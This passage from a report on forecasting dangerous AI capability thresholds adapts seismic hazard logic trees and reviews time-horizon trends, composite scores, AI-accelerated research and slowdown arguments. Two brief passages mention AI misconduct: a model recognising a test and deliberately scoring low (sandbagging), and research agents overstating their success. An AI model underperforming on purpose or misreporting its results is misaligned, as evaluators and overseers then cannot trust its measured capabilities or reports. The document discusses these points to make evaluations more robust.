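### Who measures

The simplest rule is to accept the company's own announcement, as the Metaculus question did. Forecasters must then predict both what the company's models can do and what it will choose to report. Epoch AI suspects that some respondents to its survey gave probabilities that were too low, partly because they expected OpenAI to underreport rising risks.

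Companies may also depart from their own definitions. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or otherwise ignore the crossing. He also expects companies to act on an obvious danger that their wording misses. According to the brokerage Webull, Anthropic now acts as though its models have crossed its threshold for significant help with chemical or biological weapons. This would count as a crossing if the forecasting question resolved on precautions, but might not if it required a measured result.

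Outside evaluators have less reason to bias the answer, but they can still disagree. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that its progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2, its threshold. Zinner recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, but most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. The public can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

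A SSHAC study could appoint five people to decide whether the event has happened. They would have access to confidential results, have no ties to the company or the integration team, and publish a decision by majority vote within a fixed time. The integration team would still be forecasting a judgment, but it would know who would make it and by what rules.

### Tests that stop working

A test saturates when the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer measure improvement. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had saturated by early 2026, and the company relied on other evidence, including a staff survey, for its judgment about its research threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. According to the blog post *Anthropic's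 August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of automated research had also saturated by August.

Saturating a test should not count as crossing the threshold, because a perfect score on an easy test is weak evidence of a dangerous capability. The plan can specify a harder test in advance and have evaluators run the same models on both tests to link their scales. If the harder test saturates as well, the five judges would have to use other evidence.

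A model may also recognize that it is being tested, which was one of the concerns at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe. It could then deliberately do badly. The judges should therefore accept a low score as a "no" only if the evaluators have tried hard to get a better performance and looked for signs that the model was holding back. Otherwise they should record the result as undetermined. If the results are a clear "no" in March, undetermined in June and a clear "yes" in October, the crossing happened between March and October, and the team can still score its forecast against that interval.

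### Assumed conditions

The date when an AI model crosses the threshold may depend on whether a government passes a law limiting the training of AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute asks for separate answers under slow and rapid AI progress. A study could similarly ask for separate answers with and without such a law.

Suppose a team gives an 80% chance that no such law will take effect before the end of 2027. It puts the chance of a crossing by then at 50% without the law and 20% with it. The overall probability is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44. A company deciding whether to start its security work needs the 44% figure. A legislator would be more interested in the gap between 50% and 20%, but that gap may not equal the effect of the law, because legislators are more likely to act when AI is advancing quickly.

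A forecast that assumes no new law also becomes impossible to score if one passes. It is better to include regulation in the logic tree and assume away only events that would make the question meaningless, such as the company closing down.

### Rewriting Anthropic's threshold

Rewriting a threshold can lose much of its meaning, as with Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The rewrite starts from a doubling in the pace of progress because that is easier to measure than the ability to replace the research staff.

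Anthropic defines a doubled rate as two years of normal progress in one year. In its example, computing power grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of AI grows ninefold. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so a doubled rate would mean 81-fold growth in one year. Doubling the researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate, because twice the input doesn't always produce twice the progress.

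The policy applies if Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" the doubling. The company relied on expectation when it declared the threshold met in its investor filing of November 10, 2026, citing future models and its overall rate of progress rather than observations of current models. Zinner compared three versions of the filing. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened. On November 10, it kept that admission and removed the statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

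Including expectations makes sense in a safety policy, since the research behind a faster trend is already finished by the time the trend appears in test scores. But it makes the threshold awkward to forecast, because an outsider has to predict when the company will change its own prediction. A question about Anthropic's announcement would have resolved "yes" on November 10, while a question about an observed doubling would have stayed open.

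A forecastable version might read: "When will Anthropic's best models, released or internal, first have gained at least 20 points over the previous twelve months on an index that normally rises 10 points a year?" The index and its numbers are invented. The table compares this version with the policy.

| Anthropic's policy | Forecastable version | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The company observes or expects a doubling | Evaluators observe it over twelve months | Early warning, perhaps by a year |
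| Progress in AI's aggregate capabilities | Points on an index of named tests | Abilities that the tests don't cover |
| Double both the rate expected without significant AI help and the fastest rate sustained without it over at least three model generations | 20 points, against a baseline of 10 set in the plan | Later corrections to the baseline |
| Automation is plausibly a substantial cause | Three of five judges think automation caused at least half of the extra progress | Cases in which automation is a plausible cause but not a likely one |
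| If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely | No equivalent | The difference between a lasting change and a single jump |
| Alternatively, models could replace the whole research staff | A separate question | A single answer on whether Anthropic has met its threshold |

Early warning is the most serious loss, but the forecast can restore it. Anthropic could decide, for instance, that it "expects" a doubling whenever an independent study gives at least a 50% chance of observing one within the next year. Its expectation would then have a stated probability and date, so outsiders could check the expectation later.

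The other weakness is the sharp line at 2. Factors of 1.97 and 2.03 are almost the same in practice, and measurement error could easily turn one into the other. Seismologists avoid this problem by calculating the hazard for many levels of shaking. An AI study could do the same by giving the probability of reaching 1.5, 2 and 3 times the baseline rate by each date. The study would then still be useful if Anthropic later moved its threshold from 2 to 1.5.

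### What the European Union requires

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice have already agreed to make forecasts of this kind. They must divide serious risks into tiers and estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. This requirement appears to cover internal models, because it refers to having a model, not releasing one.

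The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company has to justify it, including its assumptions and uncertainties. The company may draw on surveys, combined forecasts and estimates made jointly with other developers. A SSHAC study sponsored by several companies would fit this description well. But the code doesn't prescribe a method, so a company could also submit a rough range of dates with a short explanation.

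The forecasts go into each company's safety framework. The company must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework or an update to it, and must normally reassess the framework at least once a year. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the underlying law on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). The office could use the same powers to ask how a company arrived at its forecast dates.

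## Collecting and judging models of AI progress

After settling the threshold, the team collects the published models of AI progress and asks what goes into each one, how well it has predicted so far, and what evidence would rule it out. The models fall into five families: trends in the length of task that AI can complete, trends in test scores, models in which computing power drives progress, models in which AI speeds up AI research, and arguments that progress will slow down. Any judgment about which models are defensible is provisional, because no integration team has questioned their proponents.

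### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes with a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the measurement. Professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve for the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time T, which has this form:

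P(success) = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^β)

H is the 50% time horizon, since the chance of success is one half when T equals H. The exponent β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

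If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows from H₀ to H₁ in d × log₂(H₁/H₀) months. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time of seven months for models released since 2019, possibly falling to four in 2024. A later blog post, *METR Time Horizons*, puts growth at tenfold a year after METR revised its tasks in January 2026, which means a doubling every 3.6 months. According to the post, this rate suggests a median of three years to artificial general intelligence. Growth from 16 hours to 160 hours, about a month of work, would take 23 months if the horizon doubled every seven months and 12 if it doubled every 3.6.

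The best argument for this model is that the trend has been steady. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It also found similar trends in other domains, though at different absolute levels. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

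The horizons themselves are much less certain. In the same analysis, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a four-month doubling time, that would shift a crossing date by almost five months. Measured human times are also scarce for long tasks, where they matter most. In its January revision, METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

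Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found another problem. Tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may explain some of the early growth in the horizon, but it can't explain the recent growth, which happened well above 30 minutes.

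*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's newest measurements, which added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. For a threshold about automated research, this matters more than the missing human times, because research consists partly of deciding what is worth testing.

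Longer software tasks may not help much either. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR researcher points out that agents had already written imperfect versions of a browser and a C compiler, work that would take a person weeks or months. The researcher suspects that METR will struggle to invent software tasks that can still measure the best agents' horizons.

### Composite capability scores

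A composite score combines many tests, so the series can continue after some of them saturate. The usual method comes from educational testing. It gives each AI model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a slope a, and estimates them all together from

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

With a slope of 1, a model whose ability is one unit above a question's difficulty answers it correctly 73% of the time. The best-known score of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

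Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the closest thing in AI to a SSHAC team's evaluation of rival curves. Epoch fitted eight curves to four measures of progress: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems. The curves ranged from a straight line, y = a + bt, to a hyperbola, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which goes to infinity at the date t₀. Epoch repeatedly fitted each curve to the data up to a given date and checked how well it predicted the next six months.

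Progress had sped up on three of the measures. A pair of straight lines predicted best overall, with a steeper line for models that reason step by step before answering than for models that don't. Performance jumped once when reasoning models arrived, then improved two to three times as fast as before. But several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate. A single straight line predicted best on WeirdML, perhaps because developers had not trained their models for its restrictive format.

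A SSHAC team could keep several of these curves to forecast a year or two ahead. Even if the hyperbola predicts the next six months well, the team should probably reject it as a long-range forecast, because no test score can become infinite.

The latest forecast from this family is *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. They extended the recent rate of progress in a straight line and concluded that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably exist by the end of 2027. This milestone is reached roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers with no AI. It is close to Anthropic's criterion of replacing its research staff, but more demanding.

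Composite scores are convenient because they cover many models over a long period. Their main weakness is that a high score may not translate into useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met its standard for an employee. The three measures that accelerated also consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train models with reinforcement learning.

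### Computing power and algorithmic efficiency

This family explains progress by its inputs. Effective computing power E is the physical computing power C multiplied by the efficiency A of the algorithms:

E = C × A

Capability then rises by a fixed amount each time E doubles. If C and A both triple each year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, AI would reach a threshold at 1,000 times today's effective computing power in ln 1000 / ln 9 ≈ 3.1 years.

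The model is most useful for working out what happens if an input changes. If C grows by a factor of only 1.7 a year, which is half the old growth on a logarithmic scale, the same threshold is 4.2 years away. If efficiency growth slows equally, because researchers have less computing power for experiments, the wait is 6.3 years. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how much algorithmic progress relies on experiments that need scarce chips.

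Computing power is easier to forecast than most inputs because developers must order chips and build data centers well in advance. Efficiency is harder to forecast because analysts usually infer it from the progress that computing power doesn't explain, so errors elsewhere end up in the estimate. No recent forecast appears to use this mechanism alone, and the version with a constant growth rate for efficiency has become hard to defend. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration, so something else must have sped up.

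### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

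That interval assumes one way of analyzing the data. With other reasonable choices, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The drop might mean that Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its growth, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. A SSHAC team would need to keep both explanations unless Anthropic released enough data to rule one out.

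Outsiders also lack some of the data behind the 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that the scores of public models alone could reflect a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, with progress otherwise unchanged, but he thinks the internal models rule out that interpretation. He quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it calls this judgment very uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, that share implies that AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

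OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), dated November 18, looks at individual research tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the success rates of agents working without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. The length of task they could do at a given success rate therefore at least roughly doubled in seven months, which fits METR's trend. But agents still failed on more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, whereas the best models' horizons were too long for METR's test suite to measure reliably. Real research is evidently harder for AI than METR's tidy tasks. Success rates also ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing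 the code that serves models to users. These figures are the company's own estimates, and they may be too high for research in general if staff mostly give agents work that suits agents.

Epoch's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI can come up with a good research idea. Agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In the published technique, an AI model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The best agent achieved 15% of that technique's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The agents also overstated their success. The test covered only one technique, and many human researchers would also fail to match a recent published advance.

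*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* came to a similar conclusion using "shadow evaluations", in which an agent tackles the central question of a good paper that is not yet public. It found that agents lacked creativity and judgment.

These results are consistent with METR's, because a human researcher who has the ideas can work much faster if AI writes the code and monitors the experiments. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic models to calculate that a researcher's output had therefore at least doubled, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Even if Kwa is right, the pace of progress hasn't necessarily doubled.

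### Models in which AI speeds up AI research

Let S be progress measured in years at the old rate, and u the current pace as a multiple of that rate. Then

dS/dt = u(S)

Without help from AI, u stays at 1. In a feedback model, better AI raises u, which brings still better AI sooner. Bottlenecks and diminishing returns push u back down.

Suppose u is now 1.7 and a threshold is two years away at the old rate. If u stays at 1.7, AI crosses the threshold in 14 months. If u rises by 0.5 for every year's worth of progress, it takes 11 months. If u falls by 0.3 because ideas get harder to find, it takes 17 months. Today's value of u matters about as much as the feedback over such a short distance, but the feedback would matter far more for a more distant threshold.

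The AI Futures Project's model is the most developed published example. It represents "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, and lets automation change the rate of progress. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the team, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, all the authors predicted one in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

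The update by Lifland and colleagues compares six methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher | Main input or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through recent progress | July or September 2027 | The recent pace continues |
| Exponential growth in how much AI helps staff | Mid-2028 | Staff's own reports |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | A chart from Anthropic |
| Speed-up per point of the ECI | July or December 2027 | The ECI, plus staff reports or an assumption that all the speed-up happened in the past year |
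| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | Better software alone can sustain the feedback |
| AI Futures model, filtered | February 2027 | METR's estimate for Anthropic |

The best support for feedback models is that AI now seems to be measurably accelerating research, as they predicted. But this group's model didn't predict that it would happen so soon. Less than three months before the update, even the model's most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would have raised the pace of research to 1.7 times the old rate by November. The group looked for the cause but couldn't reach a strong conclusion. One bad miss doesn't exclude a model, especially when the observation is so uncertain, but a SSHAC team would want an explanation before relying on the model again.

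The filtered version, which gives the earliest date, is more doubtful. It keeps the old model and discards every simulated future that doesn't match METR's estimate. Fewer than one in 25 simulations reached that pace, so the February date comes from the extreme settings of a model whose forecast had just been wrong. The dates become later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026.

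Staff reports are weak evidence too. METR (2026) faulted the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR had earlier found that people give poorly calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Shortages of chips, electricity, training data or money could slow AI progress. Fitting an S-shaped curve to past scores won't show when this will happen, so a slowdown model has to rely on evidence about those inputs. METR rejects such curves for time horizons because it has seen no slowdown yet, and tiny changes in the data would produce very different estimated ceilings.

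*METR Time Horizons* makes the most specific argument, attributing the fast recent growth to reinforcement learning, which started from a small share of developers' computing power and could therefore grow much faster than the total. Suppose, for illustration, that reinforcement learning uses 5% of the total and grows tenfold a year, while the total triples. Its share reaches 17% after one year and 56% after two. In the third year it would need more computing power than the developer has, so from then on it can grow only as fast as the total.

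The post therefore predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. If the doubling time went from 3.6 months back to 7 after half a year, the rise from 16 to 160 hours would take about 18 months instead of 12. The evidence so far is against this prediction, since METR found faster progress at Anthropic in October 2026, but growth could still slow by the end of 2027.

OpenAI sees computing power and hard-to-automate tasks as possible constraints, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Such tasks take up a growing share of researchers' time as AI does the rest. If a fifth of the work has to proceed at human speed, even infinitely fast AI can speed up the whole by at most a factor of 5. This would leave plenty of room for the pace of progress to double, but it would prevent AI from replacing the research staff. A team forecasting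 both of Anthropic's criteria would need to apply this argument to each separately.

Money has not been a constraint so far. Revenue helps pay for chips, and Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Growth like that has to end soon, because at the eightfold rate a company with $50 billion in revenue would reach about $26 trillion in three years, close to the size of the American economy. The slowdown might still come too late to delay the threshold much.

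Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating over the next year. This is evidence against an imminent slowdown, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* adds that some bottlenecks may be invisible now because they aren't yet blocking anything. The possible bottlenecks it lists include limited computing power and the need for data from real-world experiments.

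### Shared data and assumptions

The six methods of the AI Futures Project mostly agree on 2027. Their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent forecasts would be, because several use the same information from Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues say that METR's report was the biggest influence on their forecasts. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, which Mowshowitz quotes, also suggests nearly full automation by the end of 2027, but it relies on Anthropic's automation data, as one of the six methods does.

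This overlap makes the average of the forecasts less reliable. If n forecasts are equally uncertain and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasts. Six forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 6/5, or 1.2, independent forecasts. The true correlation among the six methods is unknown, but a seventh that used METR's estimate would clearly add very little.

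Other links between sources are easier to miss. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures directly from METR, so a horizon trend on Epoch's site does not confirm METR's. Anthropic's capability index is a version of Epoch's. In a February progress report, METR (2026) mentions a timelines model by one of its researchers that is a simplified version of the AI Futures model. Agreement between the two models would show that the result survives simplification, but not that their shared assumptions are right.

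Even when time horizons and composite scores use different questions, they share a weakness because both come mainly from work that a computer can check. If skill at such work stopped carrying over to open-ended research, both trends could continue without models reaching the threshold. Figures on chip supply, Epoch's invention test and the shadow evaluations are more independent. A SSHAC team would learn more by repeating those two tests on each new generation of models than by collecting more extrapolations.

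In this provisional sorting, a "variant" belongs under another model in the logic tree and shouldn't count as a separate alternative.

| Model | Standing | Evidence that would exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon with a constant doubling time | Defensible for well-specified tasks. Doubling times of 3.6, 4 and 7 months are variants | A clear, lasting change in the doubling time on long tasks with measured human times |
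| Accelerating composite scores | Partly a variant of the time-horizon trend, because both measure mostly programming and mathematics | New scores that fall back to the old straight line, or evidence that Anthropic's older scores were too low |
| Composite scores at the pre-2025 rate | Hard to defend for programming and mathematics, but still possible for skills that developers haven't targeted | The same acceleration on unfamiliar or open-ended tests |
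| Computing power with constant growth in efficiency | Hard to defend after METR's assessment | Confirmation at other companies that progress sped up without extra growth in computing power |
| AI Futures model | Defensible if its authors can explain the recent miss. The METR researcher's simplified model and the filtered version are variants | AI does much more of the research, but progress doesn't speed up |
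| Extrapolations of staff reports and automation levels | Variants of one another, because both rely on companies' accounts of how much AI helps | Controlled trials in which AI saves far less time than the companies report |
| Slowdown as reinforcement learning catches up | Defensible | Horizons still growing tenfold a year at the end of 2027, with reinforcement learning already using most of the computing power |
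| Lasting limit from tasks that AI can't automate | Defensible for replacing the research staff, but weak against a mere doubling of the pace | Agents repeatedly match new human inventions in tests like Epoch's |

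## Building the logic tree and computing the forecast

Once the integration team has decided which models are defensible, it has to combine them into one forecast. Seismologists have used logic trees for this since 1984. The AI examples below are proposals with invented numbers.

### Nodes, branches and weights

A node is a question that the evidence leaves open, such as how fast AI's time horizon is doubling, and its branches are the possible answers. Experts use their judgment to give each branch a weight, and the weights at a node must add up to one. A path through the tree takes one branch at every node, so each path is a complete model with its own forecast. The weight of a path is the product of the weights of its branches.

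Let T be the time until an AI model crosses the threshold. The probability of a crossing by time t is

P(T ≤ t) = Σ wᵢ P(T ≤ t | branch i)

Here "branch i" means a complete path, wᵢ is its weight, and P(T ≤ t | branch i) is the probability of a crossing by t if that path is right. If one path has a weight of 0.3 and gives a probability of 50%, and the only other path gives 10%, the forecast is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 22%.

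The branches represent epistemic uncertainty. Aleatory variability goes inside each path, as a spread of possible crossing dates around a central one.

### Overlaps and gaps

The formula works only if exactly one branch at each node is right, meaning the branches are mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive. In *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Bommer and Scherbaum doubt that real trees can meet this requirement.

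Two values of the same parameter clearly exclude each other, but two models may overlap. In *Philosophical aspects of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA)*, Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini (2023) warn that this overlap can be hard to detect from the equations. They also describe a trade-off in which a tree with a few very different models may leave something out, while a tree with many models probably counts some of them twice.

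Suppose an AI team gives equal weight to the time-horizon trend, the trend in composite scores, and a slowdown. Each trend implies a 40% chance of a crossing within a year and the slowdown implies 5%, so the forecast is 28%. But the two trends rely on much the same kinds of tests. If the team treats them as variants of one model and splits the weight equally between that model and the slowdown, the forecast falls to about 23%.

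Some hypotheses can be true together. For example, reinforcement learning might run short of computing power, and other tasks might also be hard to automate. Each of these hypotheses needs its own node with a "yes" and a "no" branch, which gives four combinations, instead of being a rival branch at a shared node.

Gaps are harder to deal with than overlaps. Zanetti and colleagues distinguish a strong reading of "exhaustive", in which the tree must cover every possible value, from a weak one, in which it must cover only what is recognized in the scientific literature. They find the strong reading more plausible for parameters and the weak one more plausible for models. A tree can satisfy the strong reading for a doubling time, because a branch labeled "5 months" can stand for everything from 4 to 6.5 months. The weak reading seems risky in AI, where the literature is young and the forecast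 from one of its most developed models was recently far off.

Seismic trees have gaps too. MacGillivray (2020), in *Handling Uncertainty in Models of Seismic and Postseismic Hazards*, describes an official earthquake forecast for California that left out ruptures spreading from one fault to another because scientists didn't understand them well enough to model them. He concludes that such a study's results are conditional on what its authors knew, and recommends telling decision makers how strong that knowledge is, for instance by estimating how much new data would change the probabilities. An AI team could do the same for training methods not yet invented.

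### A worked example

Suppose the best AI model has a time horizon of 20 hours. The team thinks the dangerous capability will appear at either 160 hours (about a month of work), which is 3 doublings away, or 1,280 hours (about eight months), which is 6 doublings away. It gives each a weight of 0.5. It also thinks a doubling takes 3, 5 or 8 months, with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

Two answers to one question and three to the other make six paths. The central date of each is the number of doublings multiplied by the months per doubling. The team assumes that actual dates scatter around the central date m in a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3. Roughly two thirds of outcomes then fall within a factor of 1.35 of the central date, so a path with a central date of 15 months mostly gives dates between 11 and 20 months. The chance of a crossing within 12 months is

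P(T ≤ 12 | branch i) = Φ(z), where z = (ln 12 − ln m) / 0.3

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table lists the paths from slowest to fastest.

| Doublings × months | Central date (months) | Path weight | z | Chance within 12 months | Weight × chance | Cumulative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 8 | 48 | 0.10 | −4.62 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.10 |
| 6 × 5 | 30 | 0.25 | −3.05 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.35 |
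| 3 × 8 | 24 | 0.10 | −2.31 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.45 |
| 6 × 3 | 18 | 0.15 | −1.35 | 0.088 | 0.013 | 0.60 |
| 3 × 5 | 15 | 0.25 | −0.74 | 0.228 | 0.057 | 0.85 |
| 3 × 3 | 9 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.831 | 0.125 | 1.00 |

The mean is the sum of the sixth column, 0.196, or about 20%. The fastest path contributes 0.125 of that, nearly two thirds, although its weight is only 0.15.

To find a fractile, the analyst reads down the last column to the first row where the cumulative weight reaches that fractile. The weight passes 0.50 at the 18-month path, so the median is about 9%. It passes 0.84 at the 15-month path, so the 84th fractile is about 23%.

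With so few paths, fractiles can jump. The 86th fractile is 83%, because only the fastest path lies above the 85th. The 85th, which seismic studies normally report, falls exactly on the boundary between 23% and 83%, so a tiny change in a weight could move it from one to the other. Fractiles also depend on how they are calculated. According to OpenQuake's *Logic-trees*, part of the documentation for a seismic hazard program, the software draws a straight line between neighboring values. Doing that with the six points in the table would give a median of about 4% instead of 9%. The two methods would nearly agree on a tree with thousands of paths.

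Another way to smooth the steps is ensemble modeling, which Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva describe in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*. They treat the paths as a sample of what experts might believe and fit a continuous distribution to it. The sample must be unbiased, so the method can't fix a tree that leaves out one side of an argument.

Repeating the calculation for other dates gives the whole forecast:

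| Months from now | Mean | 16th fractile | Median | 84th fractile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 20% | 0.1% | 9% | 23% |
| 18 | 43% | 4% | 50% | 73% |
| 24 | 62% | 23% | 83% | 94% |
| 36 | 84% | 73% | 99% | 99.8% |

The mean is well above the median in the first year and well below it by the second. At six months, almost all the probability comes from the fastest path, which puts the mean above even the 84th fractile, so using a high fractile isn't always more cautious than using the mean.

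### Finding out what matters

The simplest sensitivity test is to assume that one branch is right and recalculate the mean.

| Assumption | Mean chance within 12 months |
|---|---|
| 3 doublings away | 37% |
| 6 doublings away | 3% |
| 3 months per doubling | 46% |
| 5 months per doubling | 11% |
| 8 months per doubling | 0.5% |

Seismologists show such results in a tornado plot, which has one row for each node. In the NRC's example, each symbol's size is also proportional to the branch's weight, so readers can see whether an extreme result comes from an alternative the team takes seriously.

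A second test splits the variance of the six forecasts among the nodes. In the example, the doubling time accounts for about 40% of the variance and the distance to the threshold for 36%. The remaining 24% comes from their interaction, since fast growth raises the 12-month probability far more if the threshold is close. MacGillivray criticizes landslide and tsunami models in which analysts vary one parameter at a time, because this misses such interactions. The NRC cautions that branches with little effect separately can have a noticeable effect together.

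The team should also test how the forecast changes with the weights. Suppose that, after seeing new data, it moves 0.2 of the weight from the 3-month doubling time to the 5-month one, making the three weights 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The path weights, from slowest to fastest, are then 0.10, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05, 0.35 and 0.05. The mean falls from 20% to about 13%. The 84th fractile stays at 23%, but the median drops from 9% to 1% because the cumulative weight now passes 0.50 at the 24-month path.

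The median is more stable than the mean when somebody makes an extreme branch more extreme, as in the committee's example of the pessimistic earthquake rate. But it can change much more than the mean when weight moves between branches.

The scatter of 0.3 is also a guess. Changing it to 0.5 raises the mean to 24% and the median to 21%. A team that couldn't agree on a value would give the scatter its own node in the logic tree.

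### Correlated branches

Multiplying the weights along a path assumes that the answer at each node is independent of the answers at the others. In AI this will often be false. If AI is already good at research, the threshold for automated research is probably close and progress is probably fast. So the team should give the 3-month doubling time more weight on the paths where the threshold is 3 doublings away.

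Suppose the weights for 3, 5 and 8 months are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 if the threshold is near, and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 if it is far. They still average 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 over the two cases, but the mean chance of a crossing within 12 months rises from 20% to 26%.

The correlation could also go the other way. Time horizons may be growing quickly because developers train models on tasks that a computer can check. In that case, a fast trend might mean that the tests are easy and that the danger lies further along the scale. Swapping the two sets of weights reduces the mean to 13%.

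The team can handle this by setting the second node's weights separately for each branch of the first. This takes more work, and the team has to ask the experts about combinations as well as individual nodes. But the range from 13% to 26% is as large as the effect of many disagreements about the weights.

### A branch in which AI never crosses

Some arguments imply that AI will never reach the threshold, for example because part of the work will always need people. On the branch for such an argument, the probability of a crossing is zero at every date. This branch belongs near the start of the tree, because the doubling time doesn't matter if the barrier is permanent.

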